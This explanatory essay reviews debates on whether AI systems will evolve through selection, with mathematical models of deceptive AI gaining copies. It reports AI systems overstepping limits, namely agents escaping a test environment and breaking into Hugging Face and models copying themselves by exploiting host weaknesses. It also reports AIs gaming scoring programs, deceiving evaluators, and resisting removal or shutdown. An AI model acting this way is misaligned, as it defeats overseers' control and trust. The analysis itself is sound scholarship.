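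Hendrycks thinks most of the processes that made animals cooperative would fail to protect people from AIs. In direct reciprocity, one individual helps another and expects help in return. In indirect reciprocity, helping earns a good reputation, which brings help from others. Both would protect people only if they had something to offer AIs. People cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, and he expects far more capable AIs to treat humans much as people treat ravens.

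Kin selection works through shared genes. By Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads when

r × b > c

where r is the relatedness of the two individuals, b is the benefit to the one that gets help and c is the cost to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so helping a sibling pays if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) An AI and a human share practically no copied information, so r is close to zero and almost no benefit would be large enough. Two copies of the same model would have an r close to 1. Kin selection would therefore make AIs favour one another over people.

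He thinks group selection has the same drawback. Cooperative groups may beat uncooperative ones, but a group of only AIs could do better than one that included less capable humans. He also does not rely on clever AIs to discover morality. That would protect people only if reason could find moral truths, those truths were good for humans, and AIs acted on them. An AI that wanted to maximize pleasure might replace humans with machines that enjoyed life more.

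These are good reasons not to expect kindness to arise by itself, but people could still select for it, which requires no kinship. The argument about reciprocity also depends on timing, because as long as people own the computers and decide which models to copy, an AI design spreads most directly by pleasing them.

### The remedies he proposes

Hendrycks expects every safeguard to have holes, so he recommends using several together. One is to give AIs better training objectives. For example, an AI could simulate a "moral parliament" and follow the result of its bargaining and votes. Each moral theory would have delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. But objectives can reward passing a test instead of behaving well. Volkswagen's cars, for example, reduced their emissions only when software detected a test.

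He therefore adds checks inside the AI, including tools for inspecting its internal workings and an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks immoral actions. A coalition of cooperating AIs could restrain from outside any AI that tried to seize power, although the coalition might itself turn against humans. He also wants regulation like that of aviation, but introduced before disasters instead of after them.

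He ends by calling for more safety research, no rights for AIs for the next several decades, and cooperation between companies and countries to end the competition. Cooperation would do the most to reduce the selection itself, while most of his technical safeguards are meant to control what selection produces.

### More and less Darwinian processes

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they think the conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. The conditions cover breeding by people as well as blind selection in the wild. Hendrycks uses them to show that selection will happen, and then predicts traits typical of blind selection. Domestic animals, whose reproduction people control, often have quite different traits.

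Hendrycks ignores this distinction because a company that must use the most competitive AI or go bankrupt has little real choice. He therefore counts nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection. But the company's customers help decide what is competitive. If they want an assistant that follows instructions, competition will favour obedience, even when the company has little choice.

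Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) offers a way to describe such differences of degree. According to O'Connor's *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2012), Godfrey-Smith places populations in an imaginary space whose dimensions are features that affect selection. These include the fidelity of copying, the amount of variation, the smoothness of the fitness landscape, and how far success depends on an individual's own features. Paradigm cases, which can evolve new and useful structures, score high on the important dimensions, while marginal cases score low on some of them. Boudry and Friederich add horizontal transfer and foresight as dimensions when they apply the scheme to AI.

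Faithful copying matters because improvements must build up faster than errors destroy them. Otherwise there is an "error catastrophe" (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011). In plants and animals, proofreading and repair keep mutations to about one per ten billion DNA base pairs copied, or fewer. Copying a file of model weights is also almost free of errors, and software can check the copy against the original. A newly trained successor is a much less faithful copy of the earlier model, since developers may keep the architecture but change the data.

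Copying an AI system exactly creates no variation, while redesigning it creates plenty but preserves traits less reliably. O'Connor's general criticism of the framework applies here, because a single score for fidelity hides differences between traits. An architecture may last through ten models, while a tendency to flatter users may disappear in the next one. Hendrycks's argument depends on how reliably AI systems inherit dispositions, which neither he nor his critics measure.

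Changes to AI systems also differ from biological variation, which consists mostly of small, undirected changes and recombinations of existing genes. Engineers make changes deliberately and can make large ones, such as replacing a whole design. A large change can achieve in one step what might take blind selection thousands of generations, so selection explains less of how AI systems develop.

A fitness landscape is smooth if small changes in a design cause small changes in fitness. On a rugged landscape, a population can get stuck because no series of small improvements leads to the better designs. Whether the landscape for AI is smooth probably depends on the kind of change. Small adjustments to a model's weights usually change its behaviour only slightly, which is why gradient descent works. Success in the market may be less smooth, since a slightly better model could take most of its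 rival's customers. Designers are less likely to get stuck than a blind process because they can jump to a very different design.

An overall smoothness score would be of little use anyway for predicting how populations evolve. O'Connor imagines one landscape that is moderately smooth throughout and another that is half flat and half rugged. They could have the same average smoothness, but populations would evolve differently on them.

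A design's success may also have little to do with its features. Lightning can kill the fittest animal, and where such luck decides most outcomes, change is close to random drift. In a less extreme case, according to Hendrycks, Microsoft's monopoly helped Internet Explorer, since certain websites required the browser and users could not remove it. An AI model whose maker already has a billion customers could have a similar advantage.

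### Features that move between lineages

Horizontal transfer is the copying of a feature between lineages instead of from parent to offspring. It is common among bacteria, and companies do something similar when they borrow ideas from one another's products. Boudry and Friederich expect a lot of it in AI, especially where companies release their models openly. This sharing tangles the branches of the family tree, and they argue that natural selection then "loses traction".

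This argument is more convincing for lineages than for features. Suppose a laboratory publishes a training method that makes models more agreeable, and ten rivals adopt it but otherwise keep their own designs. The laboratory loses its advantage, so competition between laboratories has one fewer difference to act on. But the method is now in eleven lineages instead of one. Chrome's technology similarly spread into Edge, a competing product.

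The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* adds that when people learn from others besides their parents, a trait can spread even if it lowers the fitness of those who have it. In the same way, a fashionable feature could spread through AI products even if it makes them worse. Horizontal transfer may therefore help individual features spread while weakening selection for designs that work well as a whole. Boudry and Friederich do not measure how often such transfer happens in AI.

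### What foresight changes

Boudry and Friederich consider direction by intelligent designers the most important difference between AI development and ordinary evolution. Aircraft improved partly by trial and error, but also because engineers understood aerodynamics and could predict the effects of a change. Foresight can guide which variants people create and which they keep, and Boudry and Friederich think the second matters more. Godfrey-Smith goes further in remarks on human culture that appear in Cognition and Culture's *SFI Cultural Evolution Workshop*. He argues that if people choose well enough, good designs can recur and accumulate without imitation and selection.

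Developers of neural networks have less foresight than aircraft engineers, because they often cannot predict what a model will do. Boudry and Friederich reply that animal and plant breeders chose traits successfully long before anyone understood genetics. But breeders and developers can select only for what they can observe. Hendrycks gives the example of selfishness, which centuries of punishment have not eliminated because some people behave well when watched and selfishly when they expect to get away with it. An AI might likewise behave well only during tests.

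Boudry and Friederich find this close to circular, since an AI must already be selfish before it can hide its selfishness. Natural selection could be the cause only if AIs became slightly more selfish and deceptive over many generations without their designers responding. They see no compelling reason to expect this while people control which AIs get copied. They do agree with Hendrycks about feral AI, systems that copy themselves and compete without human control over their reproduction. But they add that sufficiently intelligent feral AIs might plan their own successors, in which case selection would still not be blind.

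### How much selection a complex trait needs

*No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (Yudkowsky, 2007) makes an older argument about the amount of selection. It begins with Perry Metzger's claim that limited resources, and competitors able to pass on their characteristics, are enough to create selection pressure, and Yudkowsky asks how much. A new gene with a 3 per cent advantage has only about a 6 per cent chance of becoming universal, and takes about 768 generations if it does (which matches the formula 2 ln N / s, with an advantage s of 0.03 and a population N of 100,000). A second gene that depends on the first can then spread, because DNA changes so little over that time.

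Companies compete, sometimes create new companies, and go bankrupt, but the new companies do not resemble the old ones closely enough for selection to accumulate over many generations. Much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who cannot be copied. If a company has little in common with its great-great-grandparent, selection can accumulate over only about four generations. Bankruptcy still removes incompetent companies, but Yudkowsky compares this to the early explosion of some stars, which removes them from the night sky without making future stars last longer.

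He also compares how much information people and selection contribute. A round in which half of all companies fail can supply at most one bit, enough to choose between two equally likely designs. Ten such rounds can supply at most ten bits, enough to pick one design out of 1,024. A complex business method may take hundreds of bits to specify, so nearly all of that information must come from human thought.

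Nanodevices, imagined machines of molecular size that build copies of themselves, have almost the opposite problem. They could copy their instructions exactly for thousands of generations, and designers could encrypt the instructions so that changing one bit would scramble them all, leaving almost no heritable variation for selection to act on. The devices would also soon run out of material. If their number doubled every 1,000 seconds, within about three days they would need more atoms than the visible universe contains. Once the material ran out, evolution could continue only if new devices kept replacing old ones.

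Weights, code and training data are digital, so AI developers can pass on designs more faithfully than companies pass on their character. Developers also replace old models often. The main limitation is the small number of generations. If developers replaced their models twice a year, there would be only 40 generations in 20 years. That would be enough for a strongly favoured trait to spread. A variant that leaves 50 per cent more copies than its rivals would grow from a thousandth of the population to half in about 17 generations. With a 3 per cent advantage, it would need about 234. A complex trait made of several parts would take longer to build, because each new part would have to appear and then spread in turn.

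Hendrycks expects far more generations, perhaps millions or billions in a human lifetime, because AIs could modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour. This assumes that AIs would by then be designing their successors with little supervision. The more intelligently they did so, the less the process would resemble blind selection.

### One round of sorting, or many

A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that even one round of selection can have dramatic results. If nanodevices carried a circuit that stopped them from copying themselves, and one mutant lacked a working circuit, its descendants could spread everywhere without evolving anything new.

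Several of Hendrycks's predictions require only selection among variants that already exist, which makes them the strongest parts of his argument. AIs that merely appear useful can gain customers, AIs that are hard to remove can outlast others, and cheap AIs can replace workers. A company with looser rules can take business from a stricter one.

Rejecting models that misbehave in tests does little by itself to make deception more common. Suppose developers test 1,000 models, of which 900 behave well, 90 misbehave openly and 10 misbehave only when unobserved. If the developers reject the 90, every badly behaved model that remains is deceptive. But the share of deceptive models has risen only from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent, and repeating the same test will not raise it further. For deception to become common, deceptive models must also do better than honest ones after release, or training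 must keep producing more of them.

The claim that AIs will evolve ways around whatever safeguards people build depends on strong cumulative selection. Such selection also seems necessary for a population of AIs to develop complex strategies for spreading at human expense without anyone designing them. Hendrycks also predicts "fitness convergence", in which AIs that can edit their own values end up valuing only their own propagation. Unless the AIs chose this goal, competition would have to be intense and last long enough to eliminate AIs with other values.

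If training already gives some models a general drive for survival or power, a few rounds of sorting might make it common. Otherwise, selection would have to build the drive over many generations, and current AI development meets few of the conditions for that.

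## What animal breeding and wild populations suggest about AI

Selection has produced wild animals that mostly look after themselves and their offspring, but it has also produced obedient dogs. People who expect AI systems to evolve often expect them to become selfish like wild animals, and much of their argument rests on such biological precedents. A precedent can show that selection can produce a trait, but whether AI systems would develop it too depends on how closely their circumstances match those of the animals, and especially on who controls their reproduction.

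### Domestication

Biologists usually count a population as domesticated if people control which members reproduce. Boudry and Friederich point out that house cats meet this test only partly, because most of them choose their own mates. Dogs meet it much better, and breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient. People often kill a dog that attacks them, or stop it from breeding, so aggression lowers a dog's fitness. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's three conditions, yet it has produced nearly the opposite of selfishness.

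Boudry and Friederich think AI is in a similar position. GPT-5 exists because people decided what to build, test and release, not because GPT-4 competed with other models and left slightly different copies of itself. Even fierce competition among AI products need not favour selfish ones if customers want obedience.

Domesticating AI systems would mean that human choices determine which traits are selected, but it would not guarantee safety. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. People can also slowly change a breed without meaning to by favouring some animals over others, which Darwin called unconscious selection. Users who keep choosing the more flattering of two assistants could make flattery common in the same way.

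### Reactors and potatoes

Boudry and Friederich cite nuclear power, like aviation, as a technology that became safer under competition. It is now one of the safest sources of energy, measured by deaths per unit of energy, even counting accidents and waste, although early critics predicted that companies racing to build cheap reactors would let safety standards slip. The estimated frequency of damage to reactor cores has fallen over the decades, and some analysts now consider the safety rules excessive.

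These cases are evidence about markets and regulators more than about evolution. Nuclear regulators could concentrate on a few known dangers, such as a loss of coolant or access to uranium enrichment, but AI has no such short list. Boudry and Friederich reply that a general-purpose system will also face many kinds of tests, and that each test is a selection pressure set by people. AI may still be unsafe in various ways, but they see no reason why such tests would favour selfishness.

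AI developers also understand their products less well than nuclear engineers understand theirs, so they are more like the breeders who worked without knowledge of genetics. Those breeders got roughly what they wanted, but occasionally a crop turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again, as often happened with potatoes. Some plant breeders still rely partly on chance, using radiation to cause random mutations. So people can steer a process they do not understand, but the results will sometimes be bad surprises.

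### Evolvable AI

In April 2026, PNAS published *Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. Evolvable AI means systems that can copy themselves with heritable variation and so undergo selection. In the "breeder scenario", people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, as in domestication. In the "ecosystem scenario", systems reproduce in open surroundings and nobody sets the criteria.

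Boudry's essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes Tierra, one of the paper's examples of an ecosystem. Tierra was a program in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved, as did parasites of those parasites, though nobody had selected for either. Tierra shows what blind selection can do to software, but it doesn't show that software can escape, because it ran in a closed environment.

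Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think some current AI research is moving towards an ecosystem. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent (a program that uses a model to carry out coding tasks) from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. Boudry replies that the tests are coding benchmarks chosen by people, and that scores on them largely determine which agents are used to produce new versions. This makes the process breeding, but with less supervision than a farmer gives, because the program applies the benchmark automatically and side effects could build up before anyone looked.

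The paper also argues that AI could evolve much faster than animals, because a system could pass on what it had learned during its lifetime and add new functions directly instead of waiting for lucky mutations. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the biologist Rob Brooks explains that a language model might work out which function it needs to survive and replicate, then find suitable code and add it to itself. He compares this to horizontal gene transfer among bacteria.

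Plug-and-play acquisition of code would remove one of the main obstacles to complex evolved traits in AI, the small number of generations. But an AI that looks for code to help it survive must already be trying to survive, unless somebody told it to look. Acquiring code this way could therefore help a survival drive succeed, but it wouldn't explain where the drive came from.

The paper's largest claim is that evolvable AI could bring about a major transition in evolution. Szathmáry helped develop the concept of major transitions, which are rare changes in how life stores information or in what counts as an individual. Brooks counts seven or eight in nearly four billion years, including the change from RNA to DNA and the origin of many-celled organisms. The paper's abstract, which The Living Library reprints, refers to a possible "Life 2.0". Brooks doubts that current trends show such a transition.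 AI systems are growing, processing information in new ways and working in teams, but similar things happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

Whether AI counts as a major transition also depends on the definition. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* separates changes in how information is stored from changes that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, says that the second kind would require humans and AI to reproduce as one combined unit with its own variation and heredity. He describes present language models as "persistence without descent", because developers retrain and update them, so improvements carry over, but the models do not reproduce independently. An AI lineage could do great harm without qualifying as a major transition, so the paper's warning does not depend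 on whether it qualifies.

### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object more directly to the domestication analogy. Breeders changed the colour of fur, the taste of milk and the size of corn stalks, none of which made the animals or plants harder to control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and humans have been able to control other species because of their superior cognitive ability. Resistance to control could then become a correlated trait, one that changes because it is tied to the trait under selection.

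Dogs complicate this contrast, because breeders selected them for obedience, which is a matter of control. AI developers face the difficulty of selecting for obedience and intelligence at once. Boudry answers with chess computers, which decades of selection have made far stronger than any grandmaster but no harder to control. This is a good counterexample to the idea that greater ability of any kind brings a wish to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so it had little opportunity to become harder to control, and its history is weak evidence about agents that write code and use the internet.

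An AI would not need superior intelligence to cause trouble. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects without any intelligence. This supports the claim that evolved systems could be dangerous long before they match human intelligence, but it doesn't show that they could become dangerous quickly, since the virus's methods evolved over a long history of selection.

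### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his essay into a commentary for PNAS, which published it together with a reply. Quillette had already published a version for general readers in May, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). Both sides agree that blind evolution of AI in the wild would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and how much human selection protects against it.

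One dispute is over whether selection by many people with different aims still counts as breeding. *Evolvable AI* points out that anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public, and that later users may want different things from the original developer. A platform may favour models that keep people scrolling, and a criminal may favour ones that evade filters. The paper calls this more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that it is still breeding, even with thousands of breeders. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from countless separate decisions, many of them unconscious, and the variety of aims produced many types instead of one. He adds that if somebody breeds an AI to be addictive, the harm comes from human greed, as it does with cigarettes.

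He is right that such cases can be explained without blind selection. But domestication is reassuring partly because a breeder can stop. When thousands of people select for different things, nobody can stop more than their own part of the process.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, discuss the difficulty of choosing AI systems well. As the systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their "phenotype", a biologist's word for an organism's observable traits. Tests of outward behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks will miss the problem about 90 per cent of the time. Once released, a model handling a million tasks a day would fail about ten times daily.

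Boudry grants in *What Does AI Want?* that this is probably true and carries some risk, but answers that all breeding worked this way until recently. Breeding shows that selection on behaviour can change how a population usually behaves. It is less reassuring about rare failures, because breeders could remove the few dogs that bit people and carry on, which may not be possible after a catastrophe.

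The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that deceptive AI, whether it evolved or was trained to deceive, would gain leverage over people and could use that leverage to start reproducing with heritable variation. Boudry thinks current language models only appear to deceive. They learned from human writing, and when someone puts them in a story about a rogue AI, they continue the story. Misleading wing patterns help a moth leave more offspring, but he argues that a released model's future propagation does not depend on deceiving anyone.

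This fits poorly with his earlier essay, where he argues that deception lowers a model's fitness because laboratories retrain models that show it. If so, a design's future does depend partly on whether it deceives people and whether they notice. Selection can then act on deception, though this does not give the model a wish to survive.

Finally, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which the Rio Declaration of 1992 applied to the environment. It holds that when serious or irreversible harm threatens, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective prevention. They conclude that society should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out the harm of going without a technology. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from burning fossil fuels.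 He is open to applying the principle to irreversible catastrophes, though he doubts that expertise in machine learning qualifies anyone to say what would give a machine goals. The two sides differ less in practice, since Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

### How close AI systems are to reproducing unaided

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models for the individual skills they would need to replicate themselves. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported in December 2025 that the success rate in these controlled tests had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. The institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world.

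Müller and colleagues cite two preprints with stronger results. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), systems copied themselves without explicit instruction. In *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate* (2026), models made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but they cite the preprints because self-copying is a step towards the ecosystem scenario.

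A model can do well on each skill needed to copy itself and still fail to spread. Suppose an AI must get money, rent a computer, move its files there and start the copy. If it succeeds at each of these four steps 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, an attempt succeeds about 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴). If each copy makes five attempts before somebody shuts it down, it produces 0.65 new copies on average, and the population dies out. With ten attempts it produces 1.3, and the population grows. The population would also grow with five attempts if the success rate at each step rose to 70 per cent. When each copy produces close to one new copy on average, a small improvement in skill could therefore turn a shrinking population into a growing one.

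One commenter on Boudry's second essay argued that AI had already gone from domesticated to feral, citing an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. The incident is strong evidence that agents can break into real systems without permission, but weak evidence of a survival drive, because the agents' apparent aim was closely connected with their assigned task.

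### From an escape to a lineage

An escaped AI's copies must go on making copies to start a lineage, and they must also have heritable differences that affect their success if that lineage is to evolve. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* similarly states that computers will not evolve to become humanity's successors unless they can replicate entirely without human help and keep getting better at it.

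A tumour begins when cells escape the body's controls on their growth. Most tumours die with their host, but in a few cases the cells can move to a new host. Rainey describes tumours that have spread among dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish as independent lineages, accumulating mutations under natural selection over many generations. So part of an organism can begin to evolve by itself, but it needs a way to outlive that organism.

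Heritable variation also determines whether people could get rid of a feral AI. Suppose a million unauthorised copies are running and each clean-up deletes 99 per cent of them, after which every survivor multiplies to ten. The population shrinks to a tenth each round, and after six rounds about one copy remains. Now suppose that ten of the original million have a heritable trait that lets half of the copies with it survive each clean-up. On average their number grows to 50, then 250, then 1,250 after the third round, when only about 1,000 ordinary copies are left. From then on the population grows, and most copies have the trait.

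*Evolvable AI* illustrates this point with antibiotics, which select for bacteria that resist them. Boudry agrees that feral AI would probably be very hard to eliminate completely. But software can copy itself exactly, and a method that finds one of a million identical copies may find them all. The comparison with bacteria applies only once the copies vary, either because the AI rewrites parts of itself or because people keep modifying it.

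The starting point of selection also matters. A reader of Boudry's first essay noted that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. An escaped AI would likewise begin with whatever dispositions its developers had selected. *Evolvable AI* suggests that a "Wuhan moment" may be approaching. Boudry objects that the ancestors of the Covid-19 virus had been through a very long period of selection in wild animals, whereas AI systems have always been under human control. Müller and colleagues reply that they meant that people knew the routes to new animal-borne diseases beforehand and could have regulated them more strictly.

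### Computer viruses and parasites

Computer viruses and worms are the closest existing thing to feral AI. A virus attaches copies of itself to other programs or files, while a worm spreads across a network by itself. Both have spread for decades on computers whose owners did not want them, so software can reproduce out of control. But Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection, because they reproduce without any source of variation. Some do alter their own code to avoid detection, but only because a programmer gave them that ability.

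Boudry expects obedient AI systems to hunt down feral AI, much as antivirus software does with computer viruses. A new virus may have an advantage for a while, but defenders update their software long before it infects every computer, and neither side wins permanently. The comparison is reasonable for an AI that spreads much as a virus does. It is weaker for an AI that could study the defences against it and devise new attacks, because ordinary viruses rely on people to do that.

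AI also has disadvantages that viruses lack. A virus is small and can run on an ordinary computer, whereas the weights of a large model may fill hundreds of gigabytes and need expensive chips to run. An agent that uses a model over the internet can be much smaller, because it may consist only of prompts, stored memories and tools, but the company that runs the model can cut off the agent's access.

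Boudry's other precedent is that parasites almost never kill off their host populations and that viruses often become less deadly. But a parasite that exterminated its only host would die out too, so the parasites alive today are a biased sample. A feral AI also wouldn't have to be a parasite. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that AI systems and people use some of the same resources, and that an efficient self-replicator would eventually divert what people need to live. Competitors can drive each other extinct, as Boudry concedes in a note about the large mammals that early humans wiped out. He expects feral AI to do less damage because it would face domesticated AI as well as humans. That depends on whether the domesticated systems are at least roughly as capable as the feral ones and remain under control.

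### Controlling reproduction

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend keeping the reproduction of AI systems under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". Their argument about antibiotics explains why, since partial control would favour systems that could evade it. But complete control is hard to reconcile with public model weights, because anyone may already have copied them. In their abstract, they also propose treating model variants as genetic material and changing selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage.

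Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, try to make these proposals enforceable. They want developers to ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" An assessor would check whether the system can start new copies of itself, whether changes to its prompts, memory or code persist, and what produces those changes. The assessor would also examine what makes some versions succeed and what the system can access, such as cloud computers or robots. Developers of high-impact agents would keep records of descent, much as breeders keep pedigrees, and could not release agents that can obtain computing power or deploy themselves without supervision.

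One of Rana and Singh's examples is Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run. They regard such systems as a reason to begin assessments soon. A single changing agent is not yet a population, but it would supply the variation for one if its altered versions could copy themselves.

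## Mathematical models of selection among AI systems

If copies of AI systems began to vary and compete, one might expect each generation to be fitter than the last. In 1930 the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published a theorem about when this happens. If offspring are exactly like their parents and generations do not overlap, mean fitness changes each generation by

change in mean fitness = Var(f) / mean(f)

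where f is fitness and Var(f) is its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. This is the Price equation with fitness as the trait and no copying errors. Since a variance is never negative, mean fitness can't fall.

In the earlier example of 100 projects, half left 1.2 copies each and half left 0.8. The mean is 1 and the variance is 0.04, so the theorem predicts a mean of 1.04 in the next round. That round has 60 projects of the first kind and 40 of the second, so its mean is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04, as predicted. The mean stops rising when only the fittest of the original variants remain, because the variance is then zero.

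Mutation removes this guarantee. Most mutations in living things do harm, so they pull mean fitness down while selection pushes it up. A very fit variant can even lose to a less fit one whose offspring stay closer to their parent's level. Harris derives the long-run growth rate λ of a population around a peak of fitness:

λ = f_max × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

Here f_max is the fitness at the top of the peak, d is the number of traits that vary, and ν is the square of the ratio of mutation size to peak width. With only one trait varying, if a peak has a height of 2 and the typical mutation is twice its width, then ν is 4 and the population multiplies by only 0.83 each generation. If another peak has a height of 1.5 and the typical mutation is a fifth of its width, then ν is 0.04 and the population multiplies by 1.36. The population on the lower, broader peak therefore outgrows the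 other. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses support it.

An AI that designs its own successor could change far more in one generation than an animal does, so Fisher's theorem doesn't show that such AIs would become fitter.

### Programs that design their successors

Harris replaces random mutation with a tree of programs. Each program branches into the successors it might propose, each with a certain probability. Branches never rejoin, and the process never returns to an earlier point on the tree. The number of different programs that would fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, so there are plenty of possible new designs.

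A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people give to the successors it proposes. People do not control which successors it proposes. For example, if a program has a fitness of 2 and proposes design A three quarters of the time and design B one quarter of the time, each unit of the program leads to 1.5 units of A and 0.5 units of B.

Fitness doesn't have to rise under these rules. If each program proposes only one successor, which earns half as much computing power as its parent, mean fitness falls towards zero. Selection can't prevent this because there are no other successors to select. An AI could design a worse successor if it were good at the tasks people reward but poor at designing programs. Harris adds that a temporary drop in fitness might be necessary for later success.

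A program's long-term prospects therefore depend on its descendants. Harris measures these prospects with the "lineage exponent", the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation in the long run. This average is a geometric mean, because growth compounds. If mean fitness alternates between 3 and 1 in one lineage and is always 1.8 in another, the first has the higher arithmetic mean, 2. But the first multiplies by 3 every two generations, while the second multiplies by 3.24. Their lineage exponents are about 1.73 and 1.8, so the second lineage takes over.

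A descendant can't have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the descendant's lineage is part of the ancestor's. Harris illustrates this with a tree in which every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter than its parent and one less fit. The first program has a fitness of 1, and successive steps change fitness by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on. A lineage that always steps up approaches a fitness of 2. A lineage whose first step is down falls to 1/2 and can never rise above 1, because all the later steps add up to only 1/2, so its share of the population eventually vanishes.

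Fitness rises to its maximum under two further assumptions. The first is that fitness has an upper limit. The second, which Harris calls η-locking, is that every program has at least some fixed probability η of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only locked copies, so the population can't lose a good design once it has found one.

Suppose η is 0.1 and the highest fitness that any descendant can reach is 2. Locked copies of the best designs multiply by nearly 2 each generation. Unlocked programs multiply by at most 1.8, because at least a tenth of their offspring are locked. Over 50 generations, this difference multiplies the ratio of locked copies to unlocked programs by almost 200. Mean fitness therefore approaches 2, but almost every program still running is a copy that will never change. The maximum of 2 is also specific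 to this tree of descendants, and a different first program might have led to a higher one.

Mean fitness can keep rising and falling forever under the weaker assumption that every program has some fixed chance of a successor at least as fit as itself. This can also happen with locking if fitness has no upper limit. New designs could repeatedly be so successful that their offspring vastly outnumber all earlier programs, even though most of those offspring are useless.

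### When deception earns copies

High fitness is good for people only if people give computing power to the systems that benefit them. Harris considers what happens if an AI can also gain computing power by deceiving its evaluators. In this version of the model, fitness is the sum of a score for usefulness and a score for deception. Programs pass on the two traits independently, so a deceptive AI is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, both traits rise to the highest levels they can reach.

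In a simple example, three designs each start with a third of the population and make exact copies of themselves for ten generations.

| Usefulness, deception | Share if copies depend on the sum | Share if copies depend on usefulness alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 0 | 1% | 47% |
| 4, 3 | 21% | 5% |
| 5, 3 | 79% | 47% |

When selection rewards deception as well as usefulness, the design that is both useful and deceptive makes up most of the final population. The less useful deceptive design also ends with about 29 times as many copies as the useful honest one. When selection rewards only usefulness, the honest and deceptive designs with a score of 5 tie, so selection no longer favours deception but doesn't remove it.

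The result depends on the assumption that deception adds to fitness. If evaluators caught deception so often that each point of deception lowered a design's fitness by one point, the total scores would be 5, 1 and 2, and the honest design would make up more than 99.9 per cent of the population after ten generations. The result also depends on the assumption that usefulness and deception are independent. If deceiving people took resources away from useful work, the third design might be impossible, and selection would favour the second, which gives up some usefulness for deception.

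Harris recommends basing AI reproduction on automated tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. AIs might still exploit faults in the tests, but deceiving people would no longer help them reproduce. He proves his results mathematically and does not measure anything in real AI systems. His model also leaves out AIs that communicate, combine their code or respond to what people do.

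### Beliefs that look better than they are

Deception can also spread without any trait for deceiving people, if tests fail to detect harmful features. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) represents each AI model as a set of beliefs. Each belief has a score for its true value to the world and another, its "alignment signal", that determines how well it does in a test. A belief counts as deceptive if it does harm but looks good in the test, whether or not anyone intends to deceive.

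Models with higher test scores are more likely to become parents of the next generation, and their true value has no direct effect on reproduction. Each model's chance of being chosen is proportional to e^(β × score), where β sets how strongly the score matters. At β = 15, a model that scores 0.1 more than another is about 4.5 times as likely to be chosen.

The most important quantity is the correlation ρ between the two scores, which is 0 if the test reveals nothing about true value and 1 if it tracks true value perfectly. In the simplest version, the expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

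1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

Before selection, the deceptive share is 25 per cent at a correlation of 0 and about 10 per cent at 0.8. Eicher ran the simulation 50 times for each setting. After selection, the deceptive share averaged 34.7 per cent at a correlation of 0 and was zero at a correlation of 1. Average test scores stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43 across all settings, so an evaluator who saw only the scores could hardly have told these populations apart.

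Stronger selection made populations settle sooner but had little effect on where they ended up. These models inherited only beliefs that were present at the start, so selection soon had no differences left to act on. Mutation, which replaced some inherited beliefs with random ones, supplied new differences. In a later version of the simulation, mutation under strong selection raised the average final test score from 0.698 to 0.962, but the average true value was slightly negative.

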